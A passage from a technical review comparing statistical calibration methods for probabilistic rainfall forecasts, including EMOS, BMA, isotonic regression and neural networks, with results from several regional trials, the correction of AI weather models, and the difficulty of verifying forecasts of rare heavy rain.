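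In Hungary, the raw ensemble was already close to calibrated. Gamma EMOS still lowered the CRPS significantly, from 0.485 to 0.465 mm, but the gain from GEV EMOS was not significant. Both had worse Brier scores than the raw ensemble at 5 and 7 mm. Those two results are weak evidence against EMOS because, going by Baran and Nemoda's percentiles, only about 100 of the 394 wet cases exceeded 5 mm and about 60 exceeded 7 mm, and ten cities in one small country tend to get rain on the same days. EMOS again scored better than the raw ensemble at 9 mm, but with even fewer cases.

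BMA was clearly worse there than the raw ensemble. Its central interval covered 93.7% of observations instead of the nominal 83.3%, and averaged 2.85 mm wide, compared with 2.44 mm for the raw ensemble. The most likely explanation is that BMA added spread to an ensemble that already had enough.

### Why the best PoP can come from another method

In all three trials, the methods ranked differently on the CRPS than on forecasts of the probability of any rain. In Germany, EMOS and extended logistic regression tied on the CRPS, but logistic regression was clearly better for any rain. In the US Northwest, BMA had the best forecasts for any rain but the worst above 30 mm. In Hungary, GEV EMOS was well ahead of gamma EMOS for any rain but behind it on the CRPS.

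One cause is that EMOS minimises the CRPS, to which thresholds from 0 to 0.25 mm contribute very little because they span only a quarter of a millimetre. If the Brier score is 0.20 throughout that range, it adds 0.05 mm to the CRPS. Improving it by a tenth lowers the CRPS by 0.005 mm, which is 0.2% of the 2.252 mm in the US Northwest. Because one curve has to fit both low and high amounts, the fitting procedure will worsen PoP forecasts by that much for a tiny improvement at higher amounts.

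Logistic regression and BMA put more weight on whether it rains. The thresholds in the German logistic regression were mostly small, and all counted equally, however few millimetres apart they were. In BMA, the dry-day part is fitted directly to wet and dry outcomes. This does not guarantee a good PoP, and BMA's was the weakest of the three methods in Germany.

The GEV equations use the fraction of dry members as a predictor, but the direct gamma equations do not. This probably explains why GEV EMOS gave the better probability of precipitation (PoP) forecasts in both of Baran and Nemoda's trials.

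### Better than the ensemble, no better than climatology

The gains in the table are all relative to the raw ensemble, so a large gain may mean that the corrected forecast is good or only that the raw one was bad. Rain forecasts for northern tropical Africa illustrate the difference.

Vogel and colleagues tested nine global ensembles for the monsoon seasons (May to mid-October) of 2007 to 2014 against 132 gauges, which supplied about 21,000 daily observations per season. They trained EMOS and BMA on the latest 20 days of data from all the gauges in a region. Their reference forecast used only past rainfall, up to 150 amounts recorded at the same gauge within two days of the same date in each of the previous 30 years. The table gives the mean CRPS in millimetres for one-day totals, using the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

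| Forecast | West Sahel | East Sahel | Guinea Coast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 4.50 | 2.63 | 6.99 |
| Past rainfall only | 3.75 | 2.08 | 5.28 |
| EMOS | 3.75 | 2.15 | 5.25 |
| BMA | 3.71 | 2.07 | 5.20 |

EMOS improved on the raw ensemble by 17, 18 and 25% in the three regions, which would be excellent in Germany. Compared with forecasts based on past rainfall, however, it was no better in the West Sahel, slightly worse in the East Sahel and 0.6% better on the Guinea Coast. BMA did a little better than EMOS, and on the Guinea Coast it beat the past-rainfall forecasts in all eight seasons. If BMA and those forecasts were equally good, that would happen by chance only once in 256 times, so BMA's advantage there is probably real, though it is only 1.5%.

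The PoP forecasts followed the same pattern. On the Guinea Coast, the raw ensemble had a Brier score of 0.48, compared with 0.23 for both the climatological reference and EMOS and 0.22 for BMA. The corrected probabilities were reliable but rarely exceeded 70%. For most cost-loss ratios, a user would have done as well with climatology as with the corrected forecasts.

EMOS and BMA corrected the ensemble as intended, as in one forecast for Ouagadougou in August 2007. Eleven of the 52 members predicted more than 200 mm in five days, and one predicted almost 500 mm. EMOS gave a 10% chance of more than 174 mm, and BMA a 10% chance of more than 141 mm. Both distributions were narrower than the ensemble and still covered the amount that fell. Neither method could add information about which days would be wet, because the ensemble contained almost none.

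Vogel and colleagues suspect that the way global models represent thunderstorms limits forecast skill. Organised storm systems bring most of the region's rain, and small features such as differences in soil moisture over a few kilometres can set them off. The grids were too coarse to capture this, so the models used approximate formulas for storms. Large-scale conditions matter more over longer periods, so averaging over time should have helped, but for five-day totals BMA was still only 1 to 2% better than forecasts based on past rainfall. The storms also affect the monsoon winds, and the formulas may distort that too. Averaging over large areas helped more, with BMA 6 to 11% better than past rainfall for satellite estimates over boxes of 5° by 2°.

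These results are for the models of 2007 to 2014, and most of the ensembles did better in the later seasons. Models with grids fine enough to simulate storms directly could give different results.

### Analogues and the length of the archive

The analogue method searches the archive for past dates when the forecast was most like today's and uses the rainfall amounts from those dates as the new ensemble. Because it assumes no distribution family, it can reproduce any pattern of errors if there are plenty of similar dates. Comparing EMOS with it is therefore a strict test of whether fitting a parametric curve makes the forecasts worse.

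Scheuerer and Hamill compared a gamma version of EMOS with an analogue method over the contiguous United States. They forecast 12-hour rain totals up to six days ahead for each year from 2002 to 2013, training on the other eleven years. EMOS had better Brier skill at 1, 10 and 25 mm. Its advantage at 25 mm was expected, because good analogues for such heavy rain are scarce. Good analogues are common at 1 mm, so its advantage there means the gamma curve fits ordinary rain well enough. Most of the gain came from resolution, as EMOS issued high probabilities of heavy rain more often than the analogue method and was no less reliable.

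For 6 November 2006, the raw ensemble gave high probabilities of more than 25 mm of rain over Washington State, and heavy rain fell. The analogue method cut these probabilities to moderate values, while EMOS largely preserved them. Scheuerer and Hamill chose this case as an illustration, and the raw ensemble is not always so accurate, so the scores over twelve years are stronger evidence.

In *Improving short to medium range GEFS precipitation forecasts in India*, logistic regression also outperformed analogues at almost all locations and lead times up to 15 days. Both methods did worse in the monsoon and for higher rainfall amounts, because the underlying model detected heavy rain poorly.

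EMOS performed much worse with a shorter archive of past forecasts. Scheuerer and Hamill repeated the trial with a simpler set of equations and only one year of past forecasts, about 91 days per season. The Brier skill for rain above 25 mm fell by up to 0.1 for the first day, and the forecasts became overconfident, most of all at high thresholds. They then added data from 19 other grid points with a similar climate, which gave almost twice as many training cases as eleven years at a single point. The forecasts were still worse than with eleven years of data, and only about as good as with three, because the 20 points shared much of the same weather on those 91 days and so couldn't replace years with different storms.

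The German trial fitted its coefficients to just 30 days of data. Because the data came from 1,130 gauges, the coefficients were stable enough for EMOS to beat the raw ensemble. No longer archive was available for comparison, so the trial could not measure how much a few years of past forecasts would have helped with heavy rain.

### India: the right climate on the wrong days

In *A comparison of two statistical postprocessing methods for heavy-precipitation forecasts over India*, Angus, Widmann and colleagues (2024) compared EMOS with quantile mapping, the rank-based adjustment that Scheuerer and Hamill make before applying EMOS. They used one-day-ahead forecasts for the Indian monsoons of 2018 to 2022 from a 23-member global ensemble with a 12 km grid. They trained both methods separately for each grid cell on four seasons and tested them on the fifth.

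Quantile mapping reproduced the overall distribution of daily amounts better at most of the nine places examined closely, but its forecasts for individual days were worse than the raw ensemble's over most of the country. EMOS improved the CRPS in most regions, by up to about 40% in some, and the results were similar for amounts above the local 90th percentile. Quantile mapping compares all forecasts with all observations without matching them by day, so it cannot learn how reliable a forecast of 80 mm is. EMOS can learn this because it is fitted to matched pairs of forecasts and observations.

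At Shimla, when the raw ensemble gave an 80% chance of rain above the local 75th percentile, such rain fell about half the time. EMOS brought these forecasts much closer to the observed frequencies at Shimla and at most other places where the raw probabilities were too high. But it was slightly worse than the raw ensemble at telling days of heavy rain from other days, as measured by the trade-off between hits and false alarms. A likely reason is that EMOS reduces the ensemble's 23 members to their mean and variance.

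As in Africa, but on a smaller scale, EMOS was slightly worse than the raw ensemble in the dry north-west, and a forecast based on past rainfall was better than either.

A major limitation of the Indian scores is that Angus and colleagues trained and tested the methods only on days when it rained, because they were interested in heavy falls. Their EMOS therefore cannot correct the probability of rain, and the test does not penalise it for forecasting rain on dry days, which a forecaster can't identify in advance. Angus and colleagues recommend adding a separate model for the chance of rain.

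Other studies test different corrections over India. *Postprocessing of ensemble precipitation forecasts over India using weather types* (Widmann, Gonczol and colleagues, 2023) reports moderate CRPS gains one day ahead and substantial ones at longer lead times, especially over mountains and in wet regions. *Classical and Machine Learning EMOS for postprocessing precipitation forecasts over India* (Widmann, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) describes versions of EMOS in which machine learning replaces the linear equations. *Improving precipitation ensemble forecasts over India using a convolutional distributional regression framework* (Thakur, Widmann and colleagues, 2026) tests one of these versions, a neural network that uses the forecasts at all grid cells to correct each one. For 2018 to 2024, it improved the CRPS over large areas, particularly in the north and west, but made it worse at some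 central and north-eastern places. The gains in the north-west suggest that the ensemble contains some information there that the linear, cell-by-cell equations miss, although the two studies differ in members and years.

### When to use EMOS

EMOS is a good choice if the ensemble is biased or too narrow but still distinguishes wetter days from drier ones, and if the archive contains enough wet days from enough different seasons. The US Northwest ensemble met the first condition, and the reforecasts for the contiguous United States met the second. If the ensemble is already as well calibrated as the Hungarian one, the possible improvement is so small that a few months of data are not enough to show whether EMOS helps. If the ensemble has almost no information about the day's weather, as in the Sahel, EMOS can make the forecast probabilities reliable but no more useful than a forecast based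 only on past rainfall.

Before fitting an elaborate model, forecasters can check whether the corrected forecast scores better than both the raw ensemble and a forecast based on local past rainfall. The African forecasts would have looked successful in a comparison with only the raw ensemble.

For a published PoP, logistic regression should be the first method to try, since it is simpler and did better than EMOS for any rain in the German trial. A service that also wants EMOS amounts then has to keep the two consistent. If F is the EMOS distribution, one remedy is to keep its wet-day part and rescale it:

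P( Y > t ) = PoP × ( 1 − F(t) ) / ( 1 − F(0) ).

In the earlier GEV example, EMOS gave a 57.7% chance of rain and a 2.4% chance of more than 5 mm. If logistic regression puts the chance of rain at 50%, rescaling the EMOS probabilities to match lowers the chance of more than 5 mm to 2.1%. The rescaled probabilities are always consistent with the PoP, but rescaling doesn't correct errors in the shape of the wet-day distribution, and none of these trials tested the two methods together.

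## Machine-learning calibration and AI weather models

EMOS assumes that rainfall follows a chosen family of probability distributions and that simple formulas link the distribution's parameters to the ensemble. If either assumption is wrong, a longer archive will not remove the error. Several newer methods drop one or both assumptions but usually need more data. Many of the weather models that produce the forecasts are now machine-learned as well, and their rain forecasts have their own errors.

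### Isotonic distributional regression

Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting (2019), in *Isotonic Distributional Regression*, describe a method with no distribution family and no coefficients. Isotonic distributional regression (IDR) assumes only that a wetter forecast never lowers the chance of exceeding any amount. With a single predictor, such as the ensemble mean, it has four steps:

1. Put the past days in order of their forecasts.
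2. Choose a threshold, and code each day as 1 if more rain than that fell and 0 if not.
3. Apply the PAV algorithm, as in the CORP method, to merge neighbouring days that break the rising order.
4. Repeat this for every amount in the record. Together, the results give a full distribution for each past forecast.

The table applies these steps to an invented record of six days.

| Forecast (mm) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
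|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed (mm) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Chance of any rain | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chance of more than 2 mm | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Chance of more than 5 mm | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

For a new forecast between two past ones, IDR interpolates. A forecast of 3 mm gets a 67% chance of rain and a 25% chance of more than 2 mm. A forecast of 20 mm lies outside the record, so it gets the distribution of the wettest past forecast, which here puts all the probability on 9 mm. Six days are far too few, but even with a longer record, IDR cannot give any probability to an amount larger than the largest in its training data.

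Henzi and colleagues prove that, on the training days, no other forecasts that respect the order have a better mean CRPS than the IDR forecasts, and that the same holds for a broad class of other proper scores. An EMOS fit, by contrast, can change with the score the forecaster minimises. The IDR forecasts are also reliable at every threshold on the training days, but neither guarantee extends to new days.

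An ensemble supplies more than one predictor, so the forecaster has to define what "wetter" means. In one version, Henzi and colleagues used the high-resolution run, the unperturbed run and the mean of the other 50 members. They treated one day's forecast as wetter than another's only if all three values were at least as high. If the values conflict, the method does not compare the two days. A stricter definition of "wetter" leaves fewer comparisons and therefore less pooling. If no two days were comparable, the fitted distribution for each past day would put all its probability on that day's observation.

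They tested IDR on forecasts of 24-hour rainfall at the Brussels, Frankfurt, London and Zurich airports, one to five days ahead, using the European Centre's 52-member ensemble. They compared it with BMA, EMOS with a censored GEV distribution, and a censored logistic regression on square roots. EMOS and BMA worked best when trained on the latest 720 days. IDR used all available training data, about 1,500 days for London and 2,500 to 3,000 for the other airports. The test covered 2015 and 2016, with about 700 days per airport.

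IDR gave better PoP forecasts than EMOS, but generally not better forecasts of rain amounts. The censored logistic regression had the best CRPS overall, with IDR close behind and often ahead of BMA. Henzi and colleagues suggest that IDR did less well on amounts because it cannot extrapolate beyond the largest past observation and their version ignored the ensemble spread. Neither limitation matters much for PoP forecasts.

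*Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) later separated the CRPS of the same forecasts into parts for miscalibration and discrimination, as CORP does for the Brier score. In that analysis, the raw ensemble discriminated very well but was poorly calibrated. EMOS and the censored logistic regression kept more of that discrimination than IDR and BMA, which were better calibrated. Dropping the fixed distribution family therefore improved calibration but reduced discrimination, and the total scores were similar.

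IDR loses accuracy when training data are limited. In a simulation by Henzi and colleagues, where the true distribution was known, its mean CRPS was 2.5% above that of the ideal forecast with 500 training cases and 0.5% above it with 4,000.

IDR also has a fault that went unnoticed for several years. Biegert, Resin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Isotonic Distributional Regression*, found that its PIT values on new days cluster at simple fractions such as 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3 because of the pooling. If a pool contains ten days, every probability from it is a multiple of a tenth. Any pool with an even number of days can produce 1/2, but only pools whose size is a multiple of three can produce 1/3, so the cluster at 1/2 is larger. Histograms with the usual 10 to 20 bins largely hide these clusters, while one with 100 bins shows them clearly.

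Smoothing the distributions removed most of the clusters and barely changed the CRPS (from 0.4397 to 0.4395 for wind), but it made the histogram uneven in other ways. Biegert and colleagues used wind speed and simulated data. The clustering is probably weaker for rain, because the randomised PIT spreads dry days over a range instead of placing them at one value. It matters little to a user who wants the chance of rain tomorrow, since it hardly changes the CRPS.

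### Neural networks that output a distribution

A distributional regression network uses the same family of curves as EMOS but replaces the simple formulas with a neural network. Its inputs are the ensemble mean and spread, other forecast variables such as humidity, and facts about the place. The network outputs the parameters of the curve, and training adjusts its weights to minimize the mean CRPS on past days. EMOS is the special case in which the outputs are linear in a few inputs. With a network, an ensemble mean of 5 mm can lead to a wide distribution in unstable air and a narrow one in steady frontal rain, without anyone writing a formula for the difference.

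*Distributional Regression U-Nets for the Postprocessing of Precipitation Ensemble Forecasts* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to a whole map. A U-Net is a type of network first designed for images. Its first half repeatedly summarises the map at coarser scales to detect broad features, such as a rain band approaching a mountain range. Its second half returns to the original grid, using copies of the finer maps from the first half to restore local detail. The result at each grid point therefore depends on the forecast for the surroundings, much as in Scheuerer's neighbourhood method, but the network learns how to weight the surrounding points.

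Their forecasts were for three-hour rainfall over southern France, 21 hours ahead, from a 17-member French ensemble. The main steps were:

1. For rain and five related variables, calculate the ensemble's mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation at each of 21,504 grid points.
2. Add seven fixed maps, including altitude, distance to the sea and the shape of the terrain.
3. Train the U-Net on 1,091 days, using radar estimates corrected with rain gauges as the observations.
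4. Average the forecast distributions of ten networks, because each training run starts from random weights and ends up slightly different.

In one version, the network outputs the three parameters of the censored, shifted gamma distribution for every point and day. Unlike in the EMOS models described earlier, the shift depends on the day's forecast, so the network can change the PoP without changing the mean or spread of the gamma curve. Another version uses a truncated bell curve for wet amounts and a separate parameter for the chance of a dry period.

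Pic and colleagues compared the U-Nets with quantile regression forests, which Météo-France already used. A forest groups past days by a series of yes-or-no questions about the forecast, then uses the rain observed on the days most often grouped with today as the forecast distribution. Like IDR, it assumes no distribution family and cannot forecast more rain than the largest past amount. The table gives results for one year of new forecasts. The last column is the share of grid points where a statistical test did not reject a flat rank histogram.

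| Method | CRPS gain over raw ensemble, whole region | CRPS gain without sea and map edges | Flat rank histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | – | – | 6% |
| Quantile regression forest | 23.5% | 23.6% | 93% |
| U-Net, censored gamma | 22.4% | 24.5% | 77% |
| U-Net, truncated bell curve | 22.3% | 24.3% | 74% |

The U-Nets roughly matched the forests on the CRPS but were less well calibrated, mainly in the areas with the most rain. Pic and colleagues think that three years contained too few heavy rainfalls for the U-Nets to learn from. The 21,504 grid points do not make up for this, because the same storms affect many of them.

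Both U-Nets also scored worse than the raw ensemble over the driest part of the region. There, every ensemble member often correctly forecast no rain, which gives a CRPS of zero, whereas a fitted distribution always leaves some chance of rain. Gebetsberger and colleagues addressed this problem in EMOS with an indicator for unanimously dry forecasts. On 3 November 2022, one U-Net also gave an unrealistically large spread, and with it a high chance of heavy rain, in an area that stayed dry. Limiting the parameters prevented such failures in the gamma version but worsened forecasts near the edges of the map.

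Pic and colleagues did not compare the network with EMOS, so its 22% gain over the raw ensemble doesn't show how much it would improve on EMOS. The Indian neural network described earlier is evidence from another region, and its benefits were also uneven. *Context-Aware Blending for Seamless Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasting* (Schubert, Hess and Primo, 2026) describes a U-Net that the German weather service is developing. It combines radar-based forecasts for the next few hours with two ensembles and changes their weights with the lead time, season and terrain.

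### Decision trees for each threshold

The Australian Bureau of Meteorology corrects its operational rain forecasts with a system called RainForests. It drops both EMOS assumptions, because it fits a separate model for each rainfall threshold and lets decision trees find the relationships. Esperson and Trotta (2026), in *Machine-learned forecasting and post-processing*, describe the procedure:

1. Choose about 25 thresholds from 0.05 to 500 mm, most of them at the low end.
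2. For each threshold, train a sequence of small decision trees to predict whether the rainfall exceeds it. Each new tree corrects the remaining errors of the earlier ones. The Bureau allows up to 400 trees with at most five end points each.
3. Adjust the results so that the chance of exceeding an amount never rises as the amount rises.
4. Interpolate between the thresholds to obtain a full distribution.

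The inputs are forecasts of total rain, showery rain and wind speed, along with clear-sky sunshine, which stands in for season and latitude. For some models, the inputs also include a measure of how readily air will rise into thunderstorms. The third step prevents the crossing lines that occur with separate regressions. However, because the method does not fit a curve, it has few examples to learn from at high thresholds.

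The original version trains a separate set of trees for each lead time. Esperson and Trotta also tried a single set with lead time as an input, which gave each model ten times as much data. The single set had a lower CRPS at every lead time except ten days, the longest, and a much lower one at the shortest lead times. At least with their short record, the extra data outweighed the loss of detail about individual lead times.

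Esperson and Trotta report that earlier Bureau tests showed large improvements over uncorrected forecasts from physics-based models. Their own trial compared two corrected models with each other and did not include EMOS.

### Why AI weather models need correction

A conventional weather model solves equations for the physics of the atmosphere. An AI weather model is a neural network trained on decades of past weather to predict how the atmosphere changes over the next few hours. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, makes a six-hour forecast, uses it as the starting point for the next six hours, and repeats this until the full forecast is complete. It was trained mainly on ERA5, the European Centre's reconstruction of past weather, which combines observations with a physics-based model.

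Many of these models give a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error. As a result, they tend to forecast light rain over too wide an area and underestimate the peaks. For example, if a place has a 30% chance of 10 mm of rain and a 70% chance of none, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 3 mm, an amount that will not occur.

*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that the earlier version of the European Centre's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) forecast precipitation amounts below 1 mm far too often at all lead times. The revised version forecasts them only slightly more often than the Centre's physics-based model. However, the AIFS forecasts too few events above 10 mm.

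Calibration has to turn these single forecasts into probabilities and remove the drizzle. Esperson and Trotta applied RainForests to Australian forecasts from the single-forecast AIFS and from HRES, the Centre's high-resolution physics-based model. Using forecasts from March 2024 to July 2025, they trained on seven months, spread over all seasons, at 762 weather stations. They tested the corrected 24-hour totals on five other months, from one to ten days ahead.

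The corrected AIFS had a lower CRPS than the corrected HRES at every lead time, although the gap narrowed at longer ones. One day ahead, the Brier scores were equal at 0.1 mm (0.127), and the AIFS was about 5 to 6% better at 1, 5, 10 and 25 mm (0.0686 against 0.0725 at 1 mm). The AIFS did better despite having a coarser grid, 0.25° instead of 0.1°, and lacking the thunderstorm measure that HRES supplied. Its typical error was already about 9.5% smaller before correction, so calibration largely preserved an existing advantage.

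The two models had similar reliability diagrams for 2 mm, though HRES was slightly overconfident, and both became less reliable by the fifth day. At 25 mm, there were too few high-probability forecasts to judge reliability.

Esperson and Trotta measured bias by subtracting the observed rainfall from the mean of each corrected distribution. Averaged over all lead times, the bias was +0.217 mm for HRES and −0.005 mm for the AIFS. Positive and negative errors can cancel in this average, so a value near zero does not show that the forecasts were accurate. Maps of the corrected forecasts showed light rain over wide areas that satellites recorded as dry, and the correction also reduced the highest amounts, including those of a storm on the New South Wales coast in July 2025.

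Even a calibrated forecast would produce some of that light rain. If it gives a place a 10% chance of rain and wet days there average 2 mm, the mean of the distribution is 0.2 mm, so a map of means will show a little rain almost everywhere. But the effect was stronger when Esperson and Trotta trained the trees on a tenth of the data, which suggests that the short record was part of the cause. For HRES, the positive average shows a real excess. The test used the AIFS version from before the revision of light rain, so newer forecasts may do better.

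### Ensembles from AI models

Newer AI models produce ensembles directly. GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, starts from random noise and refines it into a possible weather state, so each run gives a different member. Its successor FGN varies the network's parameters at random and is trained to minimise the CRPS at each location. The ensemble version of the AIFS is also trained on a form of the CRPS. EMOS minimises the CRPS too, so these models might seem not to need it.

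A machine-learning model is calibrated, at best, against the data it was trained on. Those data are gridded reconstructions, while a rain forecast refers to a gauge, and this mismatch affects AI ensembles as much as any others. ERA5 also has known rainfall errors, particularly in Africa, where observations are sparse, and a model trained on it can inherit them.

Direct evidence on the calibration of raw rain forecasts from AI ensembles is still scarce. In the clearest comparison against station observations, Kocsis and Baran examined wind speed forecasts from the AIFS ensemble and the Centre's physics-based ensemble at more than 9,000 stations from July to November 2025. Both had too little spread, and the raw AIFS ensemble was worse, with a CRPS about 4% higher. After EMOS, the physics-based forecasts were significantly better only up to four days ahead and at fifteen days. Wind speed has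 a much shorter tail than rainfall and no lump of probability at zero, so these figures can't be carried over to rain. Still, the AIFS ensemble was trained on the CRPS and its wind speed forecasts were not calibrated at weather stations.

The most detailed comparison for rain covers only corrected forecasts. Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026), in *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*, applied IDR to GraphCast, GenCast, FGN and the European Centre's physics-based ensemble over Africa for years from 2020 to 2025, and scored the results against three rainfall data sets that blend satellite and gauge measurements. IDR turns both single forecasts and ensembles into calibrated distributions, so they can be compared directly, and the remaining differences come from how well each model's forecasts separate wet days from dry ones.

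The median improvement of the AI models over the physics-based ensemble was about 5%. They did better in wet regions and worse in dry, high ones, where the physics-based model's finer grid represents mountains better. Corrected forecasts from GraphCast, which gives only one run, were about as good as those from the FGN ensemble over the years available for both, although FGN was significantly better at longer lead times. Calibration alone can therefore provide much of the apparent benefit of an ensemble.

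In most seasons, all the models beat a forecast based on past rainfall, even at long lead times. EMOS often failed to do this for the global ensembles of 2007 to 2014 in West Africa. The two results are not directly comparable, because Vogel and colleagues used rain gauges and Nath and colleagues used gridded estimates, which are easier to forecast. Nath and colleagues also allowed some overlap between their test years and the data used to fine-tune the AI models, which may slightly raise those models' scores.

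Biegert, Koster and Lerch (2026), in *Probabilistic Benchmarks and Post-Processing for Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, tested the same idea worldwide on eight weather variables, including 24-hour rainfall. Statistically corrected single AI forecasts could beat the European Centre's ensemble up to a week ahead, but only for some variables, and the outcome depended on the model and the correction method. Developers can use a single AI forecast corrected with a simple method as a benchmark that an AI ensemble should beat if it takes much more computing to train and run.

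### Reasons to keep EMOS

The strongest reason is that AI weather models have short forecast records. The European Centre began running the AIFS ensemble operationally on 1 July 2025 and replaced it with a second version on 12 May 2026, so the first version has less than a year of live forecasts. That is less than half of the 720 days that EMOS needed at the four airports, and far less than IDR used. According to *Improved rainfall forecasts in daily use over East Africa* (2025), GenCast was slightly better than the physics-based ensemble, but it also had too few past forecasts to train a correction with either IDR or a neural network.

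AI models need so little compute that a service can quickly produce reforecasts for past years. But reforecasts for years in the model's training data will be more accurate than its live forecasts, so a correction learned from them would underestimate the errors and make the forecast distributions too narrow. GraphCast's main training data run from 1979 to 2017, which rules out most of the years in a long archive. When so few years are usable, EMOS can pool stations and train on a few weeks or months of data, as it did in Germany, though its forecasts of heavy rain will be less accurate.

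EMOS also has few parameters to estimate. The gamma and GEV versions with interchangeable members have six or seven coefficients, compared with about a million for the French U-Net. The U-Net covers a whole map, though, and a separate six-coefficient EMOS at each of its 21,504 points would have about 129,000 coefficients in total. At a single station, having few parameters is a clear advantage. For wind, Kocsis and Baran could fit EMOS to each station's own last 60 days, whereas quantile regression, which has many more parameters, needed data from groups of similar stations. EMOS had the better CRPS up to a week ahead, but the difference was significant only for the first three or four days. Quantile regression was better calibrated at all lead times.

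Forecasters can also inspect EMOS, because its coefficients show how biased the model is and how well the ensemble spread predicts the error. If a forecast looks wrong, a forecaster can recalculate it by hand from the ensemble and six numbers. Nobody can do this for a model with a million weights, which makes a failure like the French one of November 2022 harder to trace. Such failures can also happen with EMOS. Kocsis and Baran had to penalize large coefficients because extreme winds in the training data sometimes produced nonsensical fits.

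Forecasters can repair some weaknesses of EMOS without machine learning. Ghazvinian, Zhang and Seo (2020), in *A Nonhomogeneous Regression-Based Statistical Postprocessing Scheme for Generating Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecast*, studied 25 watersheds in California's American River basin, where summers are dry. They found that the censored, shifted gamma distribution had too large a shift when fitted to the local climate, and so gave too low a chance of rain. Scheuerer and Hamill's method uses the same shift in its daily forecasts.

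Ghazvinian and colleagues instead used logistic regression for the chance of rain and a truncated logistic distribution for the cube root of the amount on wet days. This two-part model has only six coefficients when the ensemble mean is above zero. It had more skill than the gamma version for both 24-hour and 96-hour totals, but the gap between the older methods narrowed for heavier rain and longer lead times. The comparison put the gamma version at some disadvantage because it left out the quantile mapping and neighbourhood forecasts that Scheuerer and Hamill normally use.

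EMOS is a weaker choice when a service has many years of consistent forecasts and several useful predictors besides rain. Kocsis and Baran, who favour EMOS for short records, acknowledge that machine-learning methods usually outperform traditional ones when they have other weather variables and long training data. Even then, EMOS and IDR are worth fitting as benchmarks because both take little effort. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) uses EMOS as the baseline for correcting two AI ensembles and one ensemble from a hybrid of physics and machine learning. Sharifi, Lerch and colleagues (2026), in *Catchment-based post-processing of probabilistic weather forecasts*, chose EMOS and IDR to correct the rainfall forecasts that feed a machine-learned flood model for small rivers.

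## Checking forecasts of rare, heavy rain

Forecasters check calibration by counting how often an event follows each forecast probability. This is difficult for heavy rain, because an archive long enough to check forecasts of any rain at all may contain only a handful of heavy-rain events. The problem affects both EMOS and the machine-learned corrections.

### How quickly the evidence runs out

An event with a base rate of 0.5% occurs about 50 times in 10,000 forecasts. Even if the forecasts are independent, that count has a standard deviation of about seven, so anything from 36 to 64 events, or two standard deviations either way, is compatible with the base rate. Measuring the frequency with a standard error of about a tenth of its value takes 100 independent events, or about 20,000 forecasts. At one gauge with one forecast a day, that is 55 years.

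The Brier score can make a forecast of rare, heavy rain look better than it is. If such rain falls in 0.5% of cases, always forecasting 0% scores 0.005, which is close to perfect on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). A forecast with 20% skill relative to the base rate scores about 0.004, only 0.001 better.

One forecast with that skill gives a 32% chance on 100 of the 10,000 occasions, and the event happens on 32 of them. It gives a 0.18% chance on the other 9,900, and the event happens on 18 of those. This forecast is calibrated and clearly useful. But in another record of the same length, the 100 occasions might easily have 23 or 41 events instead of 32, and the gain over always forecasting 0% would be 0.00045 or 0.0016. A competing forecast with 22% skill would score about 0.0001 better, which is hard to detect against variation of that size.

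Real records often contain even fewer cases of heavy rain. Almost all of the German gauges in Scheuerer's study had at most three cases above 15 mm in all of 2011.

For the Australian trial of corrected AIFS and HRES forecasts, Esperson and Trotta list Brier scores for one-day forecasts at much higher thresholds, up to 500 mm. The test covered 154 days and about 760 gauges, which gives at most about 117,000 forecasts. Multiplying a Brier score by the number of forecasts gives the total squared error. A heavy fall that the system gave almost no chance adds about 1 to that total.

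| Threshold | Brier score, AIFS (millionths) | Brier score, HRES (millionths) | Total squared error, AIFS | Total squared error, HRES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mm | 493 | 522 | 58 | 61 |
| 200 mm | 60.8 | 67.2 | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| 300 mm | 7.27 | 11.8 | 0.85 | 1.4 |
| 350 mm | 2.31 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 400 mm | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 450 mm | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.003 | 0.02 |

The AIFS scores better than HRES up to 300 mm and from 450 mm, while HRES scores better at 350 and 400 mm. Esperson and Trotta attribute the noise at high thresholds to sparse data. More specifically, almost certainly no gauge passed 350 mm. If one had, the AIFS would have needed to give that fall a chance of at least 48% to get a total as low as 0.27, and HRES would have needed at least 73% for its own total. The scores above that level therefore measure only how much probability each system gave to falls that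 never happened, and a constant forecast of 0% would have beaten both.

The 200 mm row is based on perhaps eight falls. Several may have come from a single storm on the New South Wales coast, which brought more than 200 mm to some places during the test period.

### Sparse bins in a reliability diagram

Forecasters rarely give heavy rain a high probability, so the upper bins of the reliability diagram may hold only a few forecasts. If a bin holds four forecasts of 80%, the observed frequency can be only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so the point cannot lie on the diagonal. Even if the forecasts are calibrated, the point will be at 100% in 41% of such cases, at 75% in another 41%, and at 50% or lower in the remaining 18%. Joining a few such points gives a jagged line that a reader could easily mistake for a fault in the forecasts.

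The CORP method removes the arbitrary bins, but the shortage of cases remains. If heavy rain followed the single highest forecast in the record, the CORP curve ends at 100%, even if that forecast was only 35%. If the highest forecast was a false alarm, the algorithm merges it with lower ones, and the curve ends in a flat stretch.

Errors at the low end are also hard to see, because they are small on the scale of the diagram. In the example with 10,000 forecasts, a single point in the bottom left corner represents 9,900 of them. If heavy rain followed those forecasts 0.5% of the time instead of 0.18%, there would be about 50 heavy falls instead of 18, but the point would rise by only about a third of a percentage point, which is less than the width of the dot. Enlarging the corner or using logarithmic axes makes such an error visible.

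### Resampling, pooling and local thresholds

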